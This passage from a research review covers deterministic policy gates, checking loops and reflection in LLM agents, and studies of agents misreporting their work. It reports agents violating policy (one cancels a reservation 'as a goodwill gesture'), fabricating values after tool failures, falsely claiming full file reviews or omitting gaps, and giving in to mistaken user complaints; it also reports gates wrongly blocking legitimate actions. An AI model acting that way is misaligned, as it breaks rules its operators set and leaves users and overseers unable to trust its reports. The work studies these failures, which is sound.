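The gate also works when the customer lies. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration page for a policy-enforcement tool, describes task 48, in which the customer claims to have booked that morning but the record shows a booking from 13 days earlier. Reddy and colleagues found that agents with gates passed this task in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without them passed at most 1 of 16. Repeating the rule in the prompt would probably not have helped, because the agent was misinformed about the date. The agent could have checked the date itself, but the gate checks it every time.

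### How much the gates helped

Reddy and colleagues ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times with and without the gates. They then repeated the gpt-4o-mini experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task.

| Agent and tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, all 50 tasks | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, all 50 tasks, new seeds | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini, 26 tasks where a gate fired | 13.8% | 33.1% |
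| gpt-4o-mini, 24 tasks where none fired | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| gpt-5.2, all 50 tasks | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| gpt-5.2, 18 tasks where a gate fired | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| gpt-5.2, 32 tasks where none fired | 76.9% | 74.4% |

The gains are largest on tasks where the gates rejected something, as expected if the gates caused the gains. With gpt-4o-mini, 25 of the 31 additional successes came from those tasks. The agent also became more consistent, passing 26.0% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8.0%.

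The gpt-5.2 result is less certain because it has not been replicated and its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a gain of 20.8. But another team found a similar effect with the same model. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) wrote their own airline rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying facts. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.5% to 86.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. These gains, too, were concentrated in the tasks where the system had blocked an action.

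A weakness of these experiments is that they all use the same 50 tasks. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the policy, but they chose the set of four using the same tasks they used for the evaluation. Repeating the runs with new seeds can show whether the result was luck, but not whether the gates would work on new requests. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight tasks that the team picked for their many violations, it was 30.0 points instead of 12.4.

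### Auditing each gate

Reddy and colleagues checked each gate's rejections against the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution did not include the blocked call. They also audited a fifth gate, on changes to basic-economy tickets, which they had left out of the main set.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct rejections | Precision | Change in success when removed (points) |
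|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate was almost always wrong. It blocked 40 calls that the reference solutions make, so it would have blocked an agent that was acting correctly. Even so, it was part of the main set when success rose by 12 points.

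Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the 12-point gain to the cancellation gate, which made 161 of the 257 correct rejections and was the only gate whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only 2 points, far less than expected if it produced nearly all of the gain. The gates may overlap, since the read-before-write gate would block some of the same cancellations. Noise is another possible explanation. Removing the passenger-count gate, which never made a wrong rejection, appeared to raise success by 4 points, yet a larger set of six gates scored 46.0%, higher than the main set of four. The audit is good evidence of which gates are accurate, but weaker evidence of how much each contributes.

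### What happens after the block

Reddy and colleagues are right that their gates "are not reflection", but a rejection can prompt the model to reflect. The gate blocks the forbidden change, and the model still chooses what to do next.

After a gate blocks an action, how much the model still has to do depends on the task. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so a blocked agent may only need to refuse the request. In the others, it has to find a permitted way to do what the customer needs. On task 39, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly triggered the gate instead of finding a permitted plan, and it failed all five runs. gpt-5.2 did worse with gates than without them on three tasks where gates fired.

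The rejection also carries a reason, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from this information rather than the block. To separate the two effects, Sankar and colleagues gave five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, either a bare notice that the call had not run or the violated rule with a hint. The explanation reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. It also increased the number of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly, by first meeting the missing requirement, from 34 to 48. That is still only 9.1% of denied actions, though presumably no further step could have made many of the others permissible.

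Across airline, retail and telecom tasks, these models succeeded in 72.7% of runs without a gate, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with explained denials. The drop with bare denials was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of denial was not. In this experiment, blocking prevented violations but did not improve the overall success rate.

Zhang and colleagues compared showing an agent a set of rules, advising it based on those rules, and enforcing them. They tested each version in 100 runs on airline tasks, with Qwen3-235B as the agent and the full policy in every prompt.

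| How the rules reach the agent | Success | Forbidden changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | 26 |
| Code adds the relevant facts and rules to each record the agent reads | 52% | 4 |
| Code returns a forbidden call once with a warning, then allows a repeat | 49% | 8 |
| Code refuses every forbidden call | 54% | 0 |

The success rates of the three versions with code are too close to rank. Most of the improvement apparently came from a program working out how the policy applied to a particular reservation, and the agent could often use that information without being forced to. Only enforcement stopped every violation that the rules covered. In one run with warnings, the agent accepted that the reservation didn't qualify, but cancelled it anyway "as a goodwill gesture" because the customer said a colleague had promised it.

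Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether it would have been enough to ask the model to check each action itself. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) had tested this kind of self-check a month earlier with GPT-5.4. Before each change to the database, the agent reviewed the proposed call against the policy and a checklist. The share of airline tasks it passed in all four runs rose from 46% to 50%. The share was 52% with generated Python guards and 58% with a separate model that read the whole conversation. With 50 tasks, the gap between self-checking and the Python guards is one task, so the result doesn't show that code is better. This self-check was also much narrower than the open-ended reviews that usually fail, since the model had one specific action to compare with a list.

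The same Python guards lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 72% to 58% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48% to 44%. Kang and colleagues attribute both drops to the guards rejecting legitimate changes. On the 26 tasks that required a database change, Sonnet's score fell from 50.0% to 19.2%. A gate helps less when the agent already follows the policy, but its wrong rejections do just as much harm.

Code can sometimes propose the new plan as well. Sankar and colleagues took 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call and used a program to search for a similar call that the rules would allow. The program found one for 88 of them, usually a call that sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so its effect on the agents is unknown.

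### Where there is nothing to catch

Reddy and colleagues included two negative controls, settings where they expected gates to help little. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already enforce many of the shop's rules and return an error when the agent breaks one. On eight of these tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a bug that made a gate block retries the agent had corrected.

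The other control was part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. A gate that checked whether calls fitted the available tools never fired in 200 cases, yet scores were 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. A gate that never fires can't change the results, so this is weak evidence about gates in general, but it shows that differences of a point or two can be noise.

A gate also helps only if the agent attempts violations. Zhang and colleagues found forbidden changes in 24% of Qwen3-235B's airline runs, but in only 3.5% of runs with Qwen3.6-35B, a newer and smaller model. With the gate, the smaller model's success rate went from 73.0% to 75.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of its errors were wrong flights, payment details or passenger data in calls that the policy allowed.

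A gate can still prevent wrong actions when the success rate doesn't change. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a gate on retail tasks with the open model gemma-4-26B. The gate cut the share of database changes that violated policy from 30.8% to 6.9%, while success stayed about the same, at 52.4% without the gate and 50.2% with it. Many of the violations were changes made without the customer's confirmation. The benchmark compares final states, so it gives full credit to an agent that makes the right change without asking.

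### Which rules code can check, and who writes them

The easiest rules to enforce depend only on the proposed call and the current records, such as the age of a booking or the number of passengers. Kang and colleagues counted 43 requirements in the airline policy, 29 of which depend on the conversation or on what the agent has already looked up.

Code can still handle some of those 29. The read-before-write gate needs only a log of the session. Yu and colleagues' gate records a customer's confirmation and lets it authorise only one change. Working out what a customer meant is harder. Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules extract the customer's reason for cancelling from the conversation, but Kang and colleagues object that such rules rely on keyword lists, which fail when the customer uses other words. In Sankar and colleagues' experiments, a separate model call replaced the screen on which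 a customer confirms a change, so the rule was still deterministic but one of the facts it used came from a model.

Someone also has to turn the policy into code. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand. Sankar and colleagues had a model draft 45 rules and corrected them by hand. Yu and colleagues automated more of the work. People wrote a fixed set of conditions that code can test, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and a model then matched sentences in the policy to these conditions and to the tools they should restrict.

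The model's rules were often unusable as written. One retail rule blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. Simple checks against the list of tools and their arguments repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the candidate retail rules. In a separate test without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

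A rule can also work exactly as written and be wrong. An agent for a telecom company was supposed to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that banned payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations through the gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

Rules written by hand can contain such mistakes too. The airline forbids changes to basic-economy flights but allows customers to upgrade the cabin, and the same tool does both. The model's rule blocked the tool for every basic-economy ticket, and so did a rule in the reference set that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand. Because both sets contained the same error, comparing them could not have revealed it.

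A model also doesn't produce the same rules each time. The rules Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiment blocked none of the 49 database changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. When they had a model compile the same policy again, with a slightly earlier version of the rule vocabulary, the new set blocked 10 of the 49, mostly because it was stricter about basic economy. They recommend testing each set on known cases before using it, and turning any rule that fails into a warning the agent can override.

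## Does gating raise success on whole tasks?

The airline gates raised success by enforcing a written policy, but most tasks don't come with one. Harnesses for more general tasks usually combine gates with other aids, such as planning, code execution, voting or extra models, much as VReAct combined gates with guards. The reported gains for the full harness are often large, but the gain from checking and revising is much smaller wherever someone has measured it separately.

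### Four levels of checking

Huang built the ReFlect harness, published in May 2026, around a ranking of reasoning systems by how they detect errors and recover from them.

| Level | Example | How the system detects an error | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Direct step-by-step answering | It doesn't | Nothing |
| 1 | ReAct | Tool results may reveal one | No set procedure |
| 2 | Self-Refine, Reflexion | A model writes a critique | The model tries again |
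| 3 | ReFlect | Code outside the model checks the output | Code orders a stricter retry or switches to another tool |

The main test used 300 problems, 50 from each of the six domains in the earlier pilot, and two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Huang first tried an elaborate Level 3 design. It keeps a record, outside the model, of the goals, assumptions, evidence and conflicts in a piece of reasoning. Code monitors this record, and a new conflict, for example, triggers an inspection by a separate model call. If the inspection finds a critical fault, the harness can retract an assumption and everything that depended on it.

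The record stayed almost empty. A model call was supposed to fill it after each reasoning step, but on 84% of the problems that call extracted no evidence. The triggers therefore rarely fired, and inspections and corrections each took place on about 5% of steps. Four versions of this design averaged between 15.0% and 18.7%, compared with 15.0% for direct answers. The design did poorly, but because the code rarely triggered reflection, we can learn little from this result about whether reflection helps when code does trigger it. Huang suggests that stronger models might fill the record properly, but did not test this.

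A fifth version dropped the record. For olympiad maths and financial tables, it had the model write Python programs, ran them, and took the most common result. The average rose to 28.0%.

One maths problem, for example, is to count the different numerators that appear when repeating decimals of the form 0.abcdabcd… are written as fractions in lowest terms, and to give the last three digits of the count. Qwen wrote three programs that enumerated the fractions. Two correctly printed 392 and the third, which had a bug, printed 776, so the vote chose 392. When Qwen reasoned in words, whether directly, with ReAct or with Self-Refine, it used a formula that misses many of the numerators and answered 0. The Python version solved this problem without rejecting an answer or prompting the model to reflect.

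### A scoring correction

Most of the increase to 28.0% appears to come from the scoring. Huang later rescored the financial questions and averaged three runs of each method, which changed the results considerably.

| Method | First scoring, one run | Financial questions rescored, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15.0% | 26.9% |
| ReAct | 14.2% | 26.5% |
| Self-Refine | 13.4% | 27.2% |
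| Reflexion | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Routing to Python | 28.0% | 29.3% |

Financial questions make up a sixth of the benchmark. If they alone raised the average by 12 points, the score for direct answers to them must have risen by about 70 points. This fits Huang's later experiments, in which the same two models answered 78% and 82% of the financial questions correctly without a harness. The first scoring therefore seems to have marked most of the correct direct answers as wrong. This barely affected the Python version, perhaps because a program prints a plain number that is easy to score.

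After the correction, routing to Python scores 2.4 points higher than direct answering, down from 13. A gain of about 14 points in one domain would be enough to produce this lead, and olympiad maths is the likely source. Self-Refine no longer scores below direct answering, so its low score in the first run is not evidence that self-critique does harm. Reflexion scored 0.9 points higher than direct answering but used 16 times as many tokens.

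Code can also make errors more persistent. When the Python version got a problem wrong in all three runs, it gave the same wrong answer each time in 31% of cases with Llama and 25% with Qwen, compared with about 21% for direct answers and 9 to 11% for Reflexion.

### The lightweight harness

Huang's second design extends the routing idea. Ordinary code looks at features of a problem, such as a table or a set of inference rules, and sends it to one of seven tools. Maths and financial problems go to Python with a vote, and logic problems go first to a small rule engine. Two of the tools come closer to code-gated reflection:

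- For household planning, the model proposes five plans. A 212-line program tracks the state of the house and scores each plan by how far it gets before an impossible action, such as using an object that the agent has not picked up. The harness asks for up to two retries.
- For software repair, the model writes a patch. If the patch isn't in the required format, the harness asks again.

Across six models, this harness averaged 41 to 56% on the five domains other than software repair. Household planning had by far the lowest starting scores, so averages that exclude it are also useful.

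| Model | Five domains, direct | Five domains, harness | Without household planning, direct | Without household planning, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.5% | 48.0% | 30.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.1% | 41.3% | 32.7% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.3% | 42.3% | 39.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 46.5% | 38.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.1% | 56.4% | 33.5% | 58.4% |

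Qwen's entire gain came from household planning, and so did about half of Llama's. The program that tracks the house is a real gate, and it probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain. In the main experiment, direct answers scored between 0 and 4.5% on these tasks. In the pilot, which used a different measure and only ten problems, direct answers from the two 70B-class models contained 92 to 100% of the required actions, and 70 to 80% of the plans had them in the right order. The near-zero baseline may therefore be due in large part to strict scoring in the main experiment.

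The baselines for the Claude models also look too low. Without the harness, Sonnet 4.5 answered 34% of the logic problems correctly, while Qwen2.5-72B, a much older model, answered 78% correctly. With the harness, Sonnet reached 96%. The rule engine settled only nine of the 50 logic problems by itself, so most of that improvement must have come from how the harness prompted the model and combined its answers. Something in the set-up without the harness, such as the answer format, may have lowered Sonnet's score.

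Huang claims that weaker models gain the most. Each point of lower direct accuracy went with a harness gain 1.69 points larger, but Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gain, and it counts as a weak model here only because of its strange baseline. The relationship is also partly arithmetic, because the gain is the harness score minus the direct score, so any accident that lowers the direct score raises the gain.

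### What the patch score measures

Software repair needs separate treatment because its score doesn't measure whether a patch fixes the bug, and Huang ran no tests on the patches. A reply scores 0 if it isn't a valid patch, 0.3 if it is valid but touches no code files, 0.6 if it touches code but the new lines don't parse, and 1 if they parse. Without the harness, every model replied in prose and scored 0. Scores rose to between 82 and 87% with the harness because its gate, which checks nearly the same thing as the score, sent back replies that weren't valid patches.

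The range of 41 to 56% leaves out the patch score, but the paper's prominent average of 48.8% for Llama and Qwen includes it. Without software repair, their average is about 42%. The two specialised tools raised the six-domain average from 28.9% to 48.8%, but about 14 of those 20 points came from patches in the right format, and most of the rest came from household planning. The slope of 1.69 also includes the patch score, though Huang found a similar slope without either domain.

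### Did every kind of check fail?

Huang also tested 24 Level 2 variants, in which a check could send an answer back for reflection. The checks included a verbal review, code execution, a *linter* (a program that applies fixed rules to the form of an answer) and a second model. According to the abstract, models "wrongly accept a wrong answer in at least 76% of cases", and the rate stayed between 76% and 98% whatever the mechanism. If that were a false-acceptance rate, it would be strong evidence against code checks too.

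It appears to be a different quantity. The appendix counts answers that a check marked correct but that scored below full marks, apparently as a share of all the answers it marked correct. That share depends heavily on how many answers were wrong before checking. If four out of five answers are wrong, a check that accepts everything has a rate of 80%, and so, on average, does one that accepts answers at random. A rate of 80% could therefore come from a useless check, but it doesn't show what proportion of the wrong answers the check accepted.

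The figure is especially hard to interpret because one variant's check had access to the true answer, yet its rate was still 87%. A program that compares answers with the truth should accept almost no wrong ones, so the scoring probably explains much of the figure. Answers to questions about scientific papers earn partial credit for overlapping words, so a reasonable answer can fall short of full marks. Software repairs written in prose score zero whatever they contain. These variants' overall accuracy, about 17 to 22%, also suggests that Huang scored them before correcting the financial questions, in which case some answers marked wrong were right.

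The same appendix has more direct evidence about reflection after a rejection. The code-execution check triggered reflection on 9 of Llama's problems and 54 of Qwen's, while the linter triggered it on 55 and 89. Only 28 of these 207 cases ended in a correct answer, and the figures don't show how many were correct before the reflection. The linter's rejections concerned form, so they gave the models little help with solving the problems. By contrast, in the Rust experiments by Shinn and colleagues, where reflection did help, the compiler returned detailed error logs and debugging hints.

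### A commercial spreadsheet agent

The clearest measurement of what a checking loop adds comes from *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), which evaluates Leni, a business analysis agent, on 400 spreadsheet tasks. Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of the company that makes Leni, and describes the paper as a vendor evaluation. The company's earlier figure for another benchmark had mixed single attempts with the best of several, and the paper corrects it.

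The spreadsheet loop addresses an error that the model can't easily see. Leni edits workbooks through a code library that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them, so the model finishes without knowing what its formulas produce. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits and saves the workbook.
2. LibreOffice, an ordinary spreadsheet program, recalculates every formula.
3. Separate code reads the resulting values.
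4. A small model, trained for this job, compares the values with the task and flags any discrepancy.
5. If it flags one, Opus makes a correction and the small model checks again, for at most two rounds.

Code supplies the evidence but a model gives the verdict, so this is a judge with unusually good information, not a pure gate.

Leni completed 91.25% of the tasks, 11 points more than the 80.25% that the benchmark's public leaderboard lists for Opus 4.6 with a three-line prompt. Better prompting and tools and the model's own validation accounted for 9.5 of those points. The recalculation loop added the other 1.5, or six tasks.

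| | Work correct | Work wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model approved it | 357 | 32 |
| Small model flagged it | 0 | 8, of which Opus repaired 6 |

These figures fit the formula for a trigger gate. About 10% of the workbooks were wrong, the check caught 20% of those, and Opus repaired 75% of the ones it caught. Multiplying these rates gives the 1.5-point gain. The check never rejected correct work, so the loop could only help. Dastidar estimates that catching the other 80% of errors could add up to 8 points. At the observed repair rate, it would add about 6, or less if the missed errors are harder to fix. One detail of the account is hard to reconcile with the table. The small model flagged only eight tasks, but 26 went into a second round after the agent had changed its work.

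Dastidar then had Opus do the comparison itself within the same loop, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This suggests that a model can explain away its own mistakes even when a program has just calculated the consequences. However, the small model had been specially trained for the comparison, which could also explain the drop. A third test, using a model that had neither written the workbook nor received that training, would have separated the two explanations. The result also comes from a single internal run and a difference of only four tasks.

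A gain of 1.5 points on one piece of work could add up to more over a long task. If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, each independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. A trigger gate on every step changes *p* by the same formula as it changes the accuracy of a single answer. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, the whole task succeeds 60% of the time. A check as weak as Leni's at every step raises that to 65%, and one that catches 80% of errors instead of 20% raises it to 82%.

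Dastidar's evidence doesn't confirm this prediction. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require long chains of tool use, Leni scored 75.2%, compared with an estimated 60% for the basic model with tools. Dividing the work between a planner and specialised models raised the estimate to about 74%, so the checking loop accounts for roughly one point, no more than it added on the spreadsheets. The 60% and 74% figures are rough internal estimates.

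### Reflection on insecure code

Checks can also improve one quality of the work while leaving others unchanged or making them worse. In *Reflection-Driven Control for Trustworthy Code Agents*, Wang, Quan and colleagues (2025) looked at eight common types of security flaw, such as database injection and reading past the end of an array. In their module, a model first labels a piece of code SAFE or UNSAFE. An UNSAFE label triggers reflection, and the harness retrieves similar past repairs and security guidelines to inform it. A compiler then checks the new version, and the harness stores verified repairs for later use.

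A judge therefore decides whether the agent reflects, and a code check comes later. If the judge wrongly labels insecure code SAFE, the code skips the reflection step and the harness stores it in memory as an example of safe code.

To score the results, Wang and colleagues used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of flaw.

| Model | Secure, without module | Secure, with module | Reported pass rate, without | Reported pass rate, with |
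|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93.7% | 96.6% | 88.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-coder-plus | 83.7% | 94.9% | 86.7% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 97.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |

Security improved with every model, but it is less clear whether more of the code worked. The paper defines the pass rate as the share of compiled programs that produce the expected output, but the figures match the share of programs that compiled. With GPT-4o, an average of 23.8 of 25 programs compiled, which is exactly the reported pass rate of 95.2%. For Qwen3-coder-plus with the module, the paper reports 23.7 programs that compiled and were secure but only 20.2 that compiled at all, which is impossible. The improvement in security may well be real, since it appears with all four models, but the table doesn't show how many programs were both secure and correct.

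The main ablation removes the whole module, so it doesn't separate the effect of the retrieved examples from that of reflection or the compiler check. Wang and colleagues credit the growing memory with much of the gain. Over five successive runs, the average similarity between the retrieved examples and the task rose from 0.85 to 0.98. The security rate over the same runs was 92%, 88%, 92%, 84% and 88%, which gives no sign that the more similar examples helped. Each was a new run with a larger memory, not another revision of the same program, so these results also don't support the paper's conclusion that one round of reflection is usually enough.

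### When the user is wrong

An agent can also fail a task it had completed correctly if a user objects and the agent gives in. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested a way to prevent this in October. Before the agent sees the user's next message, it privately lists the claims its work depends on, its confidence in each, and the evidence for each, such as a passing test. If the message is a vague complaint and the agent's confidence is high, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent checks it and changes the code only if the check finds an error.

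This is a prompting method rather than a gate because the model writes the list, sets the confidence values and decides what to do. Much of its evidence, however, comes from tests that a program ran. Bui works at Google and tested only Google's Gemini models.

In one session, the agent wrote a class that preserves cookies during login, and all 153 hidden tests passed. The simulated user then complained that the cookie handling "doesn't seem right" and told the agent to redo it. The standard agent apologised, rewrote the code and broke three tests. The agent with a list had recorded 95% confidence in the relevant claim and cited a passing test, so it left the code alone and asked for a failing case.

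Bui repeated this kind of test in coding sessions where the complaints were mistaken, with 20 tasks per model and method, or 40 runs for Gemini 4.0 Argon.

| Gemini model | Mistaken complaints followed by an edit, standard | With the list | Tasks passed, standard | With the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 54% | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 3.5 Flash | 56% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 3.6 Flash | 75% | 46% | 45% | 25% |
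| 3.8 Flash | 80% | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| 4.0 Argon | 58% | 23% | 30% | 35% |

Four of the five models made fewer needless edits, but only the two most recent ones passed more tasks. Bui's explanation is that a list written before any tests have run can commit the agent to an unfinished draft. Results from sessions that mixed mistaken complaints with real bug reports fit this explanation. Across the four Flash models, the standard agent passed 43.8% of tasks, compared with 27.5% when it wrote a list before every message and 36.2% when it did so only if unsure. It also fixed a larger share of the real bugs than either version with a list. When told to rerun the relevant tests before it answered, the agent again passed only 27.5% of tasks.

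The method looks more useful once the work is finished and tested. In one experiment, the complaint arrived after the agent had submitted a patch, and hidden tests determined whether it was justified. A version of the list with claims and confidence values reduced the damage from unjustified complaints with all four Flash models. With 3.5 Flash, the agent with this list had a final pass rate of 38.5%, compared with 28.2% for the standard agent. But its patches already passed more often before the complaint (31.2% against 25.5%), so more than half of the final difference can't be due to how it handled criticism.

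When agents write their list seems to matter. Bui gave agents 75 correct reports with mistaken complaints and 25 faulty ones with valid corrections. Standard agents spoiled 55% of the correct reports, those that wrote their list after reading the complaint spoiled 45%, and those that wrote it beforehand spoiled 12%. The last group still fixed 23 of the 25 faulty reports. A much simpler instruction worked almost as well. In separate runs on the same reports, agents told to stand firm unless the user offered new evidence ended with 92% of the reports correct, compared with 94% for agents with the full list.

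In one of Bui's sessions, an agent resisted a vague complaint, then cited it in its next list as evidence that the code needed revision. After another complaint, the agent rewrote the code, and the new version failed five of the six goals the old one had met. A gate would have to keep such complaints out of the evidence, which the harness could do by filling it in from its own log of test results.

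The other failure came when Bui made the list binding by adding a fixed rule that the agent must keep any claim with at least 75% confidence, whatever the user wrote. Bui's score was the average of the share of correct work the agent kept and the share of faulty work it corrected. With four models, the score fell from between 0.56 and 0.77 to about 0.50, which an agent would get by never changing anything. The rule was deterministic, but it depended on the model's confidence instead of a test result, so the agent had to keep mistakes that the model had rated at 75% or higher.

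## How often do agents misreport their work, and do model judges notice?

Like Bui's binding rule, users often have to rely on what a model writes about its own work, because few of them follow every file it opens and every command it runs. Several things can be wrong with an agent's final message or the work behind it:

- A *wrong result* is a fault in the work itself. The agent may still describe accurately what it did.
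- *False success* is a claim that the task is done when the state of the environment shows that it isn't, such as a refund that never went out.
- *Overclaiming* is reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The result may still be right.
- *Omission* is silence about a gap, such as a review that covers half the files and never mentions the other half.

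None of these definitions requires an intention to deceive. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) suggests that agents may also misreport because training favours answers that look helpful and complete, and because tools often signal failure too weakly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the signal by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and making the tool return something useless. The model never gave a false value or a false excuse when the tool marked the call as an error. It gave one in 45.3% of cases when the tool marked the call as "ok" but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". It seems more likely that the model failed to register the problem than that it planned to hide it.

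### Claiming to have read everything

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured overclaiming and omission with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks from September. The agents had to audit a billing service for security flaws (100 files), review an infrastructure set-up (100), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221), check mathematical proofs (240) and plan a software team's next block of work (519). Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools and the four open-weight models in Claude Code. The prompts asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

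A program computes from the transcript which files reached the agent:

1. Before the runs, it strips capitals, punctuation and extra spaces from every line, and keeps for each file only the lines that occur in no other file.
2. After a run, it searches for those lines in the tool results that the agent and any subagents received.
3. If at least one of a file's unique lines appears, the file counts as touched. A file name in a directory listing doesn't count.

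A file counted as read if the agent read even one line of it. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs, falsely claiming a full review in 52.8% and not mentioning the gap in 27.5%. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

| Model (100 runs each, Gemini 40) | Every file touched | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Full review falsely claimed | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
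|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
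| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |

Most of Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews did not mention the gap, so counting only explicit false claims would make it look the most honest. Opus 5 either admitted or denied the gap in every incomplete review.

False claims of full coverage were about as common among agents that had seen under a tenth of the material as among those that had missed very little. One unread file is enough to make such a claim false, so some may have been only slightly wrong, but others were extreme. In one run, Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. In another, Fable 5 opened 41 of the billing service's 100 files, claimed to have read the full source, and missed all four defects the researchers had planted.

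Code can check which files the agent read, but not what its report means. Smyth and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.8 the report and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched, and asked it to decide whether the agent had admitted, omitted or denied the gap. It gave the same verdict in all eight repeats for 91.1% of the incomplete runs. This measures consistency, not accuracy, although comparing a sentence with a list is much easier than judging a whole piece of work.

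Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% that agents missed after touching every file. The misses came largely from unread lines, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the difficult proof task. But their users knew that some of the material was unchecked.

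Splitting the reading among subagents helped only partly. In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, which suggests that delegation did not make the agents more honest. But the share of all runs that ended in a misleading report fell from 46% to 31%, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

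These rates come from five demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and chose large collections of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. On easier tasks, misreporting can be rare even with a weak model. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a pilot in which Qwen3.5-4B worked on small coding tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so no solution could pass. The model never hid the failure in 36 runs, which puts the true rate below about 8%.

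The coverage measure also doesn't show whether an agent checked what it read. When Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a faulty proof, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A search of the transcript would count that file as read.

### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined how often agents misreport ordinary work, which benchmarks do not show. They studied SWE-chat, a public collection of logs from developers' sessions with coding agents. In November they reported that 162 of 435 sampled work reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those 162 contained more than one.

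"Unfaithful" here includes claims that go beyond the evidence, even if they might be true. In one case, an agent tested a plugin against a mock client and then assured the user that it would start normally. The claim was unfaithful because the test didn't involve the real program, and the plugin hung when the user tried it. One author annotated the reports and a second verified the annotations.

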